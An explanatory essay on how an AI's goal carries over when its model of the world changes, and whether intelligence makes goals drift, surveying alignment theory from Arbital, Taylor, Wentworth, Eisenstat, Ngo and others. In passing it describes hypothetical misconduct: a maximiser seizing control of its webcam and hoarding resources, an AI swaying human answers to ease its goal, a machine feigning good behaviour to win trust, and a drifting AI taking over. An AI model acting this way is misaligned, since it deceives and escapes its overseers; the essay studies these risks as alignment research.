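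In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström examines Tegmark's argument as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. He finds the criticisms far from conclusive, but thinks they are reason for some caution about the theory's predictions.

The reason agents usually keep their goals helps explain why the theory is weakest in an ontological crisis. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates that reason with a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. The machine decides by comparing how many paperclips each choice would lead to, which gives it a good reason not to switch. In an ontological crisis this test may give no answer. If the new physics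 offers two successors to the old idea of a paperclip, the agent can't work out which would lead to more paperclips until it has decided which of them counts as a paperclip.

### Agents that never leave their old ontology

A commenter on Armstrong's typology objected that some agents could never have an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. Such an agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each way it thinks the world could be, and its utility function scores those same possibilities. When the agent gets new evidence, it updates by Bayes's rule. Each possibility's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent therefore can't move to an ontology outside its prior, and its utility function applies to everything it can ever believe.

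If the world doesn't fit any of these possibilities, the agent will become more and more confused, or it will find a way to explain what it sees in the old terms. An agent that could only believe in four-cell corridors would expect to cross a five-cell corridor in three moves, but it would need four. If its prior allowed for accidents, it might conclude that its moves sometimes fail. It would still reach the right end, and its mistake would do no harm.

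A richer prior could lead to stranger results. Suppose an agent wants as many diamonds as possible but can only believe in worlds made of classical atoms. If its prior includes every arrangement of those atoms, it could explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that a huge computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to its sensors. The agent would then regard the diamonds around it as data inside the computer. It might ignore them and try to influence the atoms outside, where it thought the real diamonds were.

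The commenter's objection is right about agents of this kind, so whether a crisis occurs depends on how the agent learns as well as on what it discovers. But as the commenter acknowledged, a utility function can stay well defined and stable and still no longer be about what its designers meant. The commenter also thought it unlikely that people would build an advanced AI by writing its prior and its utility function in the same ontology. If they build it another way, the AI may have to connect its goal to concepts it has learned for itself, long before it discovers anything in fundamental physics.

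## Methods for carrying a goal over to a new world model

If an AI learns its own concepts, someone has to identify which of them correspond to the things its goal is about. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* presents this as the task of writing a program that turns as many carbon atoms as possible into diamond, with each bonded to four others. The program can use unlimited computing power. The task leaves out human values, rival agents and the difficulty of a machine reasoning about itself, but Arbital still describes it as a very difficult open problem.

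### Two ways to lose track of diamond

The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus, and a proton as a group of quarks, but quarks may turn out to consist of something else. Arbital calls this an unknown substrate.

The programmers may also know exactly what diamond is but not where it appears in the agent's model. Arbital calls this an unknown representation. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory input, considers every program up to a certain length and running time that predicts this input. One of these programs might contain an accurate simulation of every atom on Earth. But nobody knows what format it uses, so there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in it. The programmers can interpret only the program's output, which is a prediction of what the agent's webcam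 will record.

Suppose the programmers have solved this second problem. They taught the AI atomic physics as people understood it in about 1900, and its model represents each carbon atom as a 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The AI's goal is to maximize the number of 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Then the AI discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no 6s. The obvious repair is to treat every nucleus with six protons as a 6, and shared electrons as bonds. According to Arbital, there is no known formula for making such repairs in general, though de Blanc's map between models does something similar when the models are very small.

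An agent that can believe only in classical atoms, like the one that looked for real diamonds outside an imagined computer, never reaches this repair. Arbital points out that it behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but gives every universe made of them the same score. Those universes would add the same amount to the expected score of every plan, so they could never affect the agent's choice, just as if it gave them a probability of zero. You could therefore describe the agent as having a false belief about physics or as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

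A practical AI would model the world at several levels of detail rather than entirely in atoms, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Arbital expects such an AI to find a more efficient way to represent diamond fairly early, so the goal could lose its connection to diamond in the AI's model even if the AI's idea of what diamond is stayed the same. According to Arbital, nobody has yet worked out how to do probability theory with a multi-level model, even with unlimited computing power.

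### Rescuing the utility function

A companion article, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, proposes that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default feel about the parts as you felt about the whole. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real heat, or they could decide that heat was always moving particles and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters.

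Both reactions are consistent, because neither a person who has stopped valuing heat nor a person who values moving particles will want to change. Arbital therefore appeals to people who are still confused, asking which kind of agent they would rather become, and doesn't claim that logic requires the rescue. One test is to ask what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it.

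The rule gives an easy answer for isotopes, which are varieties of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, but they form the same chemical bonds. The agent that counted 6s had been counting both all along, because its old model had no neutrons to tell them apart. Somebody who grew up knowing about neutrons would presumably call both of them carbon too. (A diamond maximiser would still have a practical reason to avoid carbon-14, half of which decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.)

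Arbital's article on ontology identification is more cautious and does not guess what a diamond maximiser would decide about carbon-14 without knowing more about the agent. It compares the question with whether a chimpanzee is a person, where people who agree about the facts of its brain can still disagree about how much to care. A careless definition could give the wrong answer. One that required six protons, six neutrons and six electrons would exclude carbon-13, about 1% of natural carbon. If an atom counted only when it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would not count.

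Even after the agent accepts all carbon isotopes, it has to decide whether more diamond means more atoms or more weight. The two seemed equivalent when everyone thought all carbon atoms weighed the same. But either choice leads to a universe most of us would call full of diamond.

Simulated diamond is a much harder case. Suppose the agent can run a detailed simulation of a crystal, in which each carbon atom has four bonds and the crystal scratches simulated glass. Under the rule for rescuing a goal, what counts as diamond depends on what diamond turns out to consist of. It hasn't turned out to consist of data in a computer, so the simulated crystal apparently doesn't count.

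Suppose the agent finds strong evidence that its own universe is a simulation. If so, its diamonds have always been data, and by the same rule they keep their value, as heat did. But the simulated crystal in the agent's computer is also data, with the same pattern. The agent could count only diamond at its own level of reality, or anything with the right pattern, and its original goal doesn't specify which.

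Whether simulated diamond counts would greatly affect what the agent does with the universe. The agent will make physical diamonds if simulations don't count, but it may build computers that simulate crystals atom by atom if they do. A perfect crystal is so regular that a few lines of code can describe one with 10^50 atoms, so if a description were enough, the agent could get a high score by storing a very large number as the atom count.

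People can sometimes also go back to what they felt before they had a theory. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that caloric was the good thing about warm objects. Once the theory was abandoned, Arbital suggests, that person should go back to the original feeling about warmth and connect it with moving particles, rather than look for the most similar fluid. Similarly, someone who thought that "good" meant "what God commands" could go back to the concerns that made this theory attractive. A diamond maximiser can't do this, because it has only its utility function and no earlier feelings. Taylor doubts that any rescue is satisfactory, and the case of simulated diamond gives that doubt some support.

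### Goals about perceptions

Programmers could try to avoid translating the goal by stating it in terms that new physics can't affect. For example, a webcam delivers data in the same format whether the world consists of atoms or quantum fields, so they could have the agent maximise the number of diamond pictures it receives.

According to Arbital, an agent scored on whether its webcam shows diamonds would build a second machine to take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. Suppose a plan for making real diamonds produces the right picture 99% of the time, because the camera occasionally points elsewhere, while fixing a screen over the lens produces it 99.9% of the time. The screen has the higher expected score. The agent might take over a great deal of matter and energy to protect the camera and the screen, without making any diamonds.

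A possible remedy is to define the goal in terms of whatever *causes* pictures of diamonds. This assumes the agent's model represents causes in a form the programmers can read. Arbital suggests limiting the agent to such models, for example networks in which each variable depends on a few others. The programmers could then show the agent photographs of real diamonds and have it trace the photographs back to the stones.

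But a photograph has many causes, including the light, the lens and the photographer. "A stone that looks like diamond" also explains every photograph, and that description would cover a good imitation. Arbital adds a stranger problem, which it credits to Christiano. If the AI can reason about distant superintelligences, they might run many simulations of an AI in exactly its position. The most probable cause of the AI's pictures would then be one of those simulations, and whoever ran them could influence what the AI aimed at.

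One commenter on the Arbital article thought the diamond example made the problem look more important than it is, since nobody expects to define human values by listing atoms. They argued that a practical AI would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to from what it perceives, and could relearn these words by the same process under the new physics. Six months later the commenter still thought this was a serious objection, and reported that Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently.

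The objection is convincing for familiar objects. Physicists didn't have to relearn how to recognise a diamond ring after discovering quarks. But the examples from which the AI learned the word "diamond" can't settle cases they don't cover, such as simulated diamond. The commenter also accepted that getting an agent to care about the world, and not only its perceptions, is a real problem.

### Utilities over events

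The usual theory of utility seems to require a bottom level of description. The utility function scores complete possible worlds, and the value of anything less specific is an average over the worlds in which it is true. If those worlds are arrangements of atoms and there are no atoms, the averages have no basis.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a different theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with mathematics by Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, probabilities and utilities belong to events, meaning anything that may be true or false, such as "there is a diamond in this box". You can always divide an event into more specific ones, and you never have to arrive at a complete description of the world. If A and B can't both be true, their utilities must satisfy

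U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

An agent can value the event that a diamond is in the box without having a view on what atoms are made of. When it learns about isotopes, it divides that event into more specific ones whose average utility equals the original utility.

Suppose a diamond in the box has a utility of 10. The agent now thinks there is a 99% chance that such a diamond is ordinary, with a utility of u, and a 1% chance that it is made of carbon-14, with a utility of v. The formula requires

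0.99u + 0.01v = 10.

The agent can set u and v both at 10. It can also set u at 10.1 and v at 0.1, so that it hardly values carbon-14 diamond. The theory allows the agent to refine its goal without a crisis, but it permits both of these combinations and many others, so it doesn't determine which refinement the agent makes.

The agent must also know how its new events relate to the old ones. If it has a plan for rearranging quarks but no idea how likely that is to produce a diamond, its old utilities won't help it judge the plan. The theory doesn't assign a utility to events with a probability of zero, so it doesn't determine what an agent's wish to save souls should become once the agent has completely ruled them out.

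The same preferences over events can also fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities, so you may not be able to tell from an agent's choices alone what it believes and what it values. The agent that cares only about fundamental carbon is an example.

### Goals about computations

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, presents a theory of agents that reason about which computations the universe is running. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world, and different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations are physically running. If the goal is about those computations, the agent can switch from a world model made of atoms to one made of fields and still know how to score outcomes.

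"Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent can use a set of probability distributions when it can't settle on one, and judge a plan by the distribution under which the plan does worst. The theory needs this kind of uncertainty to make sense of a universe "running" a program. If you are certain that 2 + 2 = 4, the answer is consistent with every possible universe, so you can't tell which ones calculated it. You have to be able to ask what would be different if the sum had come out as 5. A calculator's display would change, but a rock wouldn't. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform implies that nearly every program is always running.

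The approach looks promising for goals about minds, if a mind is a computation. A person would then count the same whether physics described her in terms of neurons, atoms or fields, and whether she lived in a brain or a computer. The approach is less suitable for diamond, which isn't obviously a computation. If you defined diamond as the computation that keeps track of its atoms, a faithful simulation of a diamond would count as much as a real one.

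The theory also limits what an agent can want. Its monotonicity principle implies that running another computation can never make things worse, but most people think it does if the computation is a mind in agony. Commenting on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after publishing it, Kosoy called this clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution Kosoy knew of involved accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. The theory was still Kosoy's best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

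### Natural latents

All these approaches would be easier to use if different world models tended to contain the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that under certain conditions they must. A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations without being one of the observations. For example, a coin's bias is a latent because you see heads and tails but never the bias itself.

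Suppose you observe two things, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know X.

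A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. You take out a coin without knowing its kind, flip it 1,000 times, and call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂.

The kind of coin mediates between the two halves. If you don't know the kind, seeing 350 heads in the first half leads you to expect about 350 in the second. If you know it's a 70% coin, you already expect about 350, and the first half adds nothing. The kind of coin is also redundant, meaning that you can work it out from either half alone. Each half of a 70% coin's flips will usually contain between 320 and 380 heads, and the chance of fewer than 250, which would make you guess the wrong kind, is less than one in a billion billion.

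Other candidates fail at least one condition:

| Candidate latent | Does it mediate? | Can you work it out from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | Yes | Yes, almost certainly |
| A full record of the first 500 flips | Yes | No, only from the first half |
| The kind of coin and the year on it | Yes | No, the flips don't reveal the year |
| The result of the first flip | No | No, only from the first half |
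| Something that never varies | No | Yes |

If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, each half would give only an estimate, usually within a few percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove their results for approximate cases too. They consider two batches of 1,000 flips of such a coin and ask which side came up more often in the first. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Their theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

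The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but their models may otherwise be completely different. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine anything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, which you can work out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

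No other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob could use the full record of the first half as his latent, because that record mediates between the two halves. Alice could then translate her latent into his terms only if she could work it out from that record. Bob could also have used the second half, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can work out her latent from either half alone.

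The result applies to an ontological crisis if Alice is the agent before its discovery and Bob is the same agent afterwards. A stone's material may well be a natural latent, since you can identify it as diamond from a chip off either end, but can infer little about the small flaws at one end from those at the other. If so, an agent whose new physics explains how the two ends are related and makes the same predictions about them must still have enough information to tell diamond from quartz. Wentworth and Lorell's own physical example is temperature, which you can measure in any part of a gas at equilibrium.

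The theorem doesn't guarantee that a concept you value is a natural latent. For example, you may value the particular diamond your grandmother wore, but you can't tell from a chip of the stone who wore it. Nobody has shown that friendship or freedom meets the two conditions, and many sets of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when the translation exists, the agents must still find out which of their words refer to which latents.

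The approximate version is also vulnerable to extremal Goodhart, where a correlation breaks down in extreme cases, because its errors are small only on average over the situations the agents expect. A translation that fails for one object in a billion in those situations could still fail for nearly everything a diamond maximiser makes.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends this idea to whole systems of concepts. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) summarises its claim as roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a body of data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on them.

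*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. Suppose a notebook on fluid mechanics has 100 pages and one on population growth has 80, and each includes the same 30 pages on differential equations. For a visitor who asks about both subjects, the clerk fetches 180 pages. If the shared pages have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects, the clerk fetches 150 pages for that visitor and no more than before for visitors with only one question. Putting everything into a single notebook would be worse, because the clerk would then fetch 150 pages for every visitor. The best arrangement gives differential equations a notebook of their own, much as we have a separate concept for them.

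Eisenstat proves that if two systems of latents are both close to optimal for the same questions, their concepts approximately correspond. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation can also handle concepts at several levels. In Gillen and Chiang's example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. The centre of each cluster is a concept, and so is the centre of each group. A perfect condensation is possible only if you can work out each latent exactly from any single observation it contributes to. You can estimate a cluster's centre fairly well, but not exactly, from one of its points, so even this simple example allows only an approximate condensation.

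In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) explains that the theory applies only to agents that already share some "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments, though they needn't agree about what the readings will be. Demski also describes a flaw in a version of the theory that measures the length of actual messages. Recording a single coin flip takes one bit, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. If each flip is stored separately, recording the coin's bias saves no space, so the bias never becomes a concept. You can fix this by storing several flips together or by allowing symbols of different lengths.

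Demski also notes that the theory doesn't account for the effort thinking takes, and that good condensations don't always exist. The rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag also seems artificial to Demski.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for weaker conditions under which two models' concepts would still correspond. In one example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from different biased dice, and the concepts are the biases. The biases can only be inferred from many observations together. Under one set of conditions, the two models' concepts match one to one if the concepts are different enough from each other. Otherwise, a small group of concepts in one model determines each concept in the other.

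Eisenstat illustrates the second possibility with a long series of random steps. Two people summarise the same walk by noting the walker's position at different times. Their notes may have no entries in common, but a few of one person's notes are enough to estimate any position in the other's fairly well. An agent could similarly reconstruct its old concept from several new ones. In unusual cases it might still have to choose among the new concepts, as people who valued "heat" would have to after learning that fires and chili peppers are hot for different reasons.

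Eisenstat would like examples that are "a bit less artificial" and doesn't yet know how widely the theorems apply. Nobody has used condensation to carry a goal over to a new model of physics.

### Asking people when a concept splits

The theories of shared concepts help most with familiar cases, while Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, is meant for unfamiliar ones. He calls it "model splintering" when features that always occurred together in the old model no longer do in the new one. The AI should then work out several ways to extend its goal that fit what it has already learned. If a plan does well on some of these versions and badly on others, the AI can ask people which version they meant or choose a plan that does well on all of them.

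A benchmark from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, uses pictures of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" printed on them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". An AI trained on these pictures might learn to recognise the expression or to read the word. Other, unlabelled pictures combine smiles with "SAD". The AI should notice that it could have learned either rule, and a person can then tell it which was intended.

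Suppose a diamond maximiser isn't sure whether to count atoms, weight or patterns, so it scores each plan from 0 to 1 on all three. Making physical diamonds might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and filling computers with simulated diamonds might score 0, 0 and 1. If the agent judges each plan by its lowest score, it will make physical diamonds, without having to decide whether simulated diamonds count as real ones.

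This works only if the intended meaning is among the candidates, and there may be a great many. If a concept can split in 20 independent ways, with two options each, there are more than a million combinations. People may also not understand the new ontology well enough to answer the AI's questions.

Arbital raises the more basic problem that the AI has to know whom to ask. An AI whose old model defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms may have as much trouble finding them in a world of quantum fields as it has finding diamonds. If some answers would make the goal easier to achieve, the AI also has a reason to influence what people say. Arbital suggests designing the AI to treat the meaning of its goal as a historical fact, which it can discover but not change.

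Some researchers have argued that no automatic method could replace people here. They consider a problem from an Alignment Research Center report on finding out what an AI knows. In this problem, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. People want a "reporter" that can read the AI's internal calculations and report whether the diamond will still be there, but they can train it only on easy cases, whose answers they can check themselves.

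For the argument to work, an automatic method must always produce a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy ones. You can then add the new cases to the training set and repeat. If you can always find a suitable predictor for the larger set, the process should stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

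Training a reporter only on plain questions of fact seems unlikely to be enough, because some cases depend on what people care about. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, each organ would work perfectly, but the dog's molecules would be reversed, so it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Geometry alone doesn't explain why mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, or why turning the dog around is harmless. To distinguish these cases, the reporter would need information about our values.

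Critics replied that the original problem excluded ambiguous cases. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" whenever a concept stopped applying clearly, and a planner could then choose a future in which the diamond was definitely safe. The process might also stop by itself once it had covered everything that followed from the training examples. One critic added that the argument assumes a suitable predictor for every larger set of cases. This assumption is very strong if those sets include cases whose meaning depends on human values, so it is not surprising that it leads to a strange conclusion.

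Supporters of the argument answered that a reporter must understand our values to know when to stop, since we usually revise a concept when it no longer serves our purposes. But they admitted they had no formal proof of impossibility and hadn't shown that the repeated process would ever reach the perfect reporter.

Given these replies, an automatic method that is allowed to stop early still seems workable. It would be more useful to an AI that only has to keep one diamond in a vault than to a diamond maximiser. The first AI can choose among plans whose results are clear, but the maximiser looks for the highest score it can find, and the highest scores may all be in cases that the reporter would call ambiguous.

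## Whether learning and competition push goals away from simple targets

A method for translating goals only helps an agent that uses it. A machine that picked up its goal in training may not have such a method, and it would keep learning, rewriting itself and perhaps competing with other machines. People in this dispute make three different predictions about what would happen to its goal as it became more intelligent.

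One prediction is that an agent's goal would stay the same as the agent gets smarter. People often read Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis this way, although he only claims that holding the goal would involve no special difficulty. According to the diagonality thesis, final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. Taylor formulated it to make Land's image of a diagonal between intelligence and goals more definite, but she doesn't believe it. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that values shift as agents get smarter but don't all end up in the same place, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that never change.

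Suppose a thousand machines with a thousand different goals all became vastly more intelligent. If their goals didn't change, they would still have the same thousand goals. Under diagonality, they would all end up with nearly the same goal. Under obliqueness, their goals would change but still differ, though perhaps less than before. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees away from being diagonal, while a commenter guessed 60. Taylor admits she isn't sure what quantity she is guessing, so we can conclude little more from the numbers than that she expects much more convergence than the commenter does.

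She objects to diagonality on the grounds that two perfectly rational agents could disagree for ever. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any utility function, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine what probability to give a claim that nobody can test.

### Taylor's reasons for expecting values to shift

Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and that a utility function is most naturally stated in some ontology. Intelligence and utility functions should therefore be correlated. This wouldn't matter much if a new model only added detail to the old one, but she thinks it usually changes the structure too. She compares this to discovering that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways. You can make your old floor plan fit only by distorting it, and rationality alone doesn't tell you which distortion is best.

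Wei Dai replied that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory translation is very weak evidence that none exists. A commenter on *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* suggests describing the goal from a fixed point of view outside the agent. A beginner and a grandmaster see a chessboard very differently, but an observer can say that both want to win. The commenter concedes that any behaviour fits many possible goals, and that narrowing them down requires assumptions about what agents are like.

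Taylor also interprets the strong thesis as the claim that an agent's program is about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the program for its goal. She objects that some goals can reuse parts of the mind that holds them. If a goal takes 500 bits, but the mind already has concepts that cover 400 of them, adding the goal takes only 100 bits. This is a good reason to expect some goals to go with some minds. But reuse shortens the code for some goals without lengthening it for any, so it doesn't show that a paperclip goal involves extra difficulty. If there is a general planning program that accepts any goal, the two lengths added together are roughly the most an agent could need, though whether such a program exists is a harder question.

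Her next argument is about bounded rationality, which means reasoning with limited time and computing power. Perfectly consistent choice takes too much calculation in a complicated world, so less intelligent agents have to use shortcuts and will have less consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can take it through all three swaps 100 times, collect three dollars and leave it with what it had at the start.

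A smarter agent would break the circle, but it could become consistent by dropping any one of the three preferences. Whether A, B or C then ranked highest would depend on which one it dropped. So intelligence can force a change in values without determining the result, which is what Taylor means by oblique. But an agent that had always ranked outcomes by their number of paperclips would have no circle to break. The argument applies to minds with inconsistent preferences, such as ours and perhaps those that training produces.

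Taylor's main model of a bounded reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A growing number of small programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. If a statement can be neither proved nor refuted, the market may settle on almost any probability, which counts against diagonality. But before it settles, the market keeps revising that probability to fit the probabilities of other statements, and the algorithm usually can't identify undecidable statements in advance. Taylor therefore sees no clean way to separate what reflection changes from what it doesn't.

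She then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the market. Its judgements about which outcomes are good would shift over time as they became more consistent. This plausibly describes a mind that starts with a vague idea of "good". But if the designers define utility as the output of a program that counts paperclips, the market will only get better at predicting that program's output, and its goal will stay the same.

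Reflection can also reveal symmetries. Someone may think that a perfect copy of himself made from different atoms would be a different person, then change his mind because physics doesn't distinguish one carbon atom from another. Taylor also mentions people who are too cautious about bets. Suppose a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. Few people would endorse refusing the second bet, so someone this cautious has a reason to become less cautious.

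Taylor finds it hard to explain such changes as new information about values that stay constant. Her evidence is that people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept the surprising conclusions, but those people may be unusual in other ways. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct to systematize our preferences* cites interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about offensive acts that harm nobody. In one story, a man has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Of twelve groups, only the University of Pennsylvania students had a majority, 73%, who could tolerate this. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled when Haidt asked why it was wrong. The habit of deriving morality from a few principles may therefore come more from a certain kind of education than from intelligence.

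A search for symmetries would also change our values more than a paperclip maximiser's, because the maximiser already values every clip equally, wherever it is and whichever atoms it contains.

### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor's next argument builds on the point that an agent's choices can fit more than one combination of beliefs and values. Suppose a machine needs iron for paperclips, thinks the iron is equally likely to be in the mountains or the desert, and gives each clip one point. A reweighted version of the machine makes the same choices. It thinks the iron has a ⅔ chance of being in the mountains and a ⅓ chance of being in the desert, but it gives each clip only half a point if the iron is in the mountains.

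| Plan | Clips if the iron is in the mountains | Clips if it is in the desert | Original machine's expected score | Reweighted machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine the mountains | 120 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Mine the desert | 0 | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| Recycle scrap | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |

Both machines will mine the desert. In fact, they will agree about every possible plan. If a plan has utilities U₁ and U₂ in the two worlds, its expected utility for the reweighted machine is

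⅔ · (U₁/2) + ⅓ · U₂ = ⅔ · (½U₁ + ½U₂).

This is always two thirds of what the original machine expects, so the two machines rank all plans in the same order.

The two machines still act alike when they get new evidence. Suppose a survey that is right 80% of the time reports that the iron is in the mountains. The original machine now gives the mountains a probability of 80%, and the reweighted machine gives them about 89%, so both switch to mining there.

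But this reweighting only works if a clip can be worth more in one world than in another. If we knew that a machine valued all clips equally, we could work out its probabilities from its choices. We might also look inside it and find one component that predicts outcomes and another that scores them. The example therefore doesn't show that a machine's values must change whenever its beliefs do. Taylor thinks this argument is weaker than the one from bounded rationality.

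It does, however, reveal an assumption in Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips. The story uses a strange belief, that clips will make us rich, to show that a mind could have a strange desire. Taylor suggests imagining that the payment comes in the distant future, perhaps in another universe, so that the belief works more like a terminal goal. People would keep revising the belief as they got smarter, asking whether the aliens were honest and what they would accept as a clip. A machine that wants clips for their own sake would still have to decide what counts as a clip, even though it doesn't have to worry about getting paid.

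### Whether radical science requires flexible values

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), Gillis argues that a mind able to do radical science can't keep a fixed goal. People usually recover from large changes in their picture of the world, and Gillis thinks this is because they don't have a single fixed utility function. On this account, your morning self weighs things differently from your evening self. When an unsettling idea arrives, all these selves work on it, along with the people whose opinions you imagine. Some selves get stuck, others find a way to go on, and they gradually merge into one whose values may have changed.

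If this is the only way to get through an ontological crisis, any AI able to make pioneering discoveries must be open to changes in its values. A machine too rigid to give up the goal of making paperclips would also be too rigid to understand humans or exploit unexpected science, so people could probably foresee the threat and destroy it. Gillis admits that this may not be very reassuring, because a more flexible machine could drift towards another alien goal and then take over.

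The argument depends heavily on flexible values being the only way through a crisis. Human experience shows that they can work, but not that they are necessary. One of Gillis's examples of pioneering science is protein folding, but the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures very accurately without anything like a crisis of values. This doesn't refute Gillis, because AlphaFold isn't an agent that revises its whole picture of the world, but it shows that a machine can solve some very hard scientific problems without flexible values. A paperclip maximiser might also keep its goal in everyday terms and use physics only to design better factories. Dai thinks people handle physics in much the same way.

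### Whether intelligence makes goals simpler

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that learning would make goals simpler. He offered it as his own version of Yudkowsky's reasoning, without endorsing it:

1. Intelligence involves finding patterns, which lets a mind represent what it knows more briefly. More intelligent minds will therefore have more compressed representations.
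2. The simplest goals add up the scores of many small, separate things and apply almost everywhere. "Make as many of these molecules as possible in this room" is more complicated than it looks, because someone has to define a room.
3. A mind also has to represent its goals, so the same pressure will simplify them. A superintelligence will tend towards filling the universe with some tiny, meaningless pattern, which Ngo calls a squiggle.

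Training might not prevent a machine's goal from becoming simpler. A machine that understood its situation might behave well to gain people's trust, whatever it wanted. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its goal, so the pressure towards simplicity could change the goal without anybody noticing.

Ngo compares the process to moral philosophy. Some utilitarians think a good life contains many different things, others care only about satisfying preferences, and hedonists care only about pleasure. Each theory is simpler than the one before and gives up more of what people ordinarily value. An extreme hedonist's ideal, a universe full of orgasmium, would closely resemble a universe full of squiggles.

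A critic replied that a goal can get a shorter description without changing. Suppose a machine has the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. When it learns what an even number is, it can describe its goal in fewer words, but the same five numbers still count as success. Another commenter pointed out that dogs seem to have more complicated goals than single-celled animals, and humans more complicated goals than dogs.

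Ngo answered that some old goals become very hard to describe in a new ontology. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. To keep exactly that goal after learning the truth, she would have to imagine a world with different physics and a huge conspiracy to fake photographs from space. Deciding that she wants to go into space or reach one of the poles would be much simpler. Similarly, air turns out to be about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, with a little argon. An agent that cared about air might start caring about gases in general, rather than decide how far the proportions can vary and still count as air.

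The critic is right if the new concept covers exactly the same cases as the old one, and Ngo is right that it often won't. But caring about gases instead of air is still far from caring about squiggles. To end up caring about squiggles, an agent would have to keep simplifying its goal after the original difficulty was gone.

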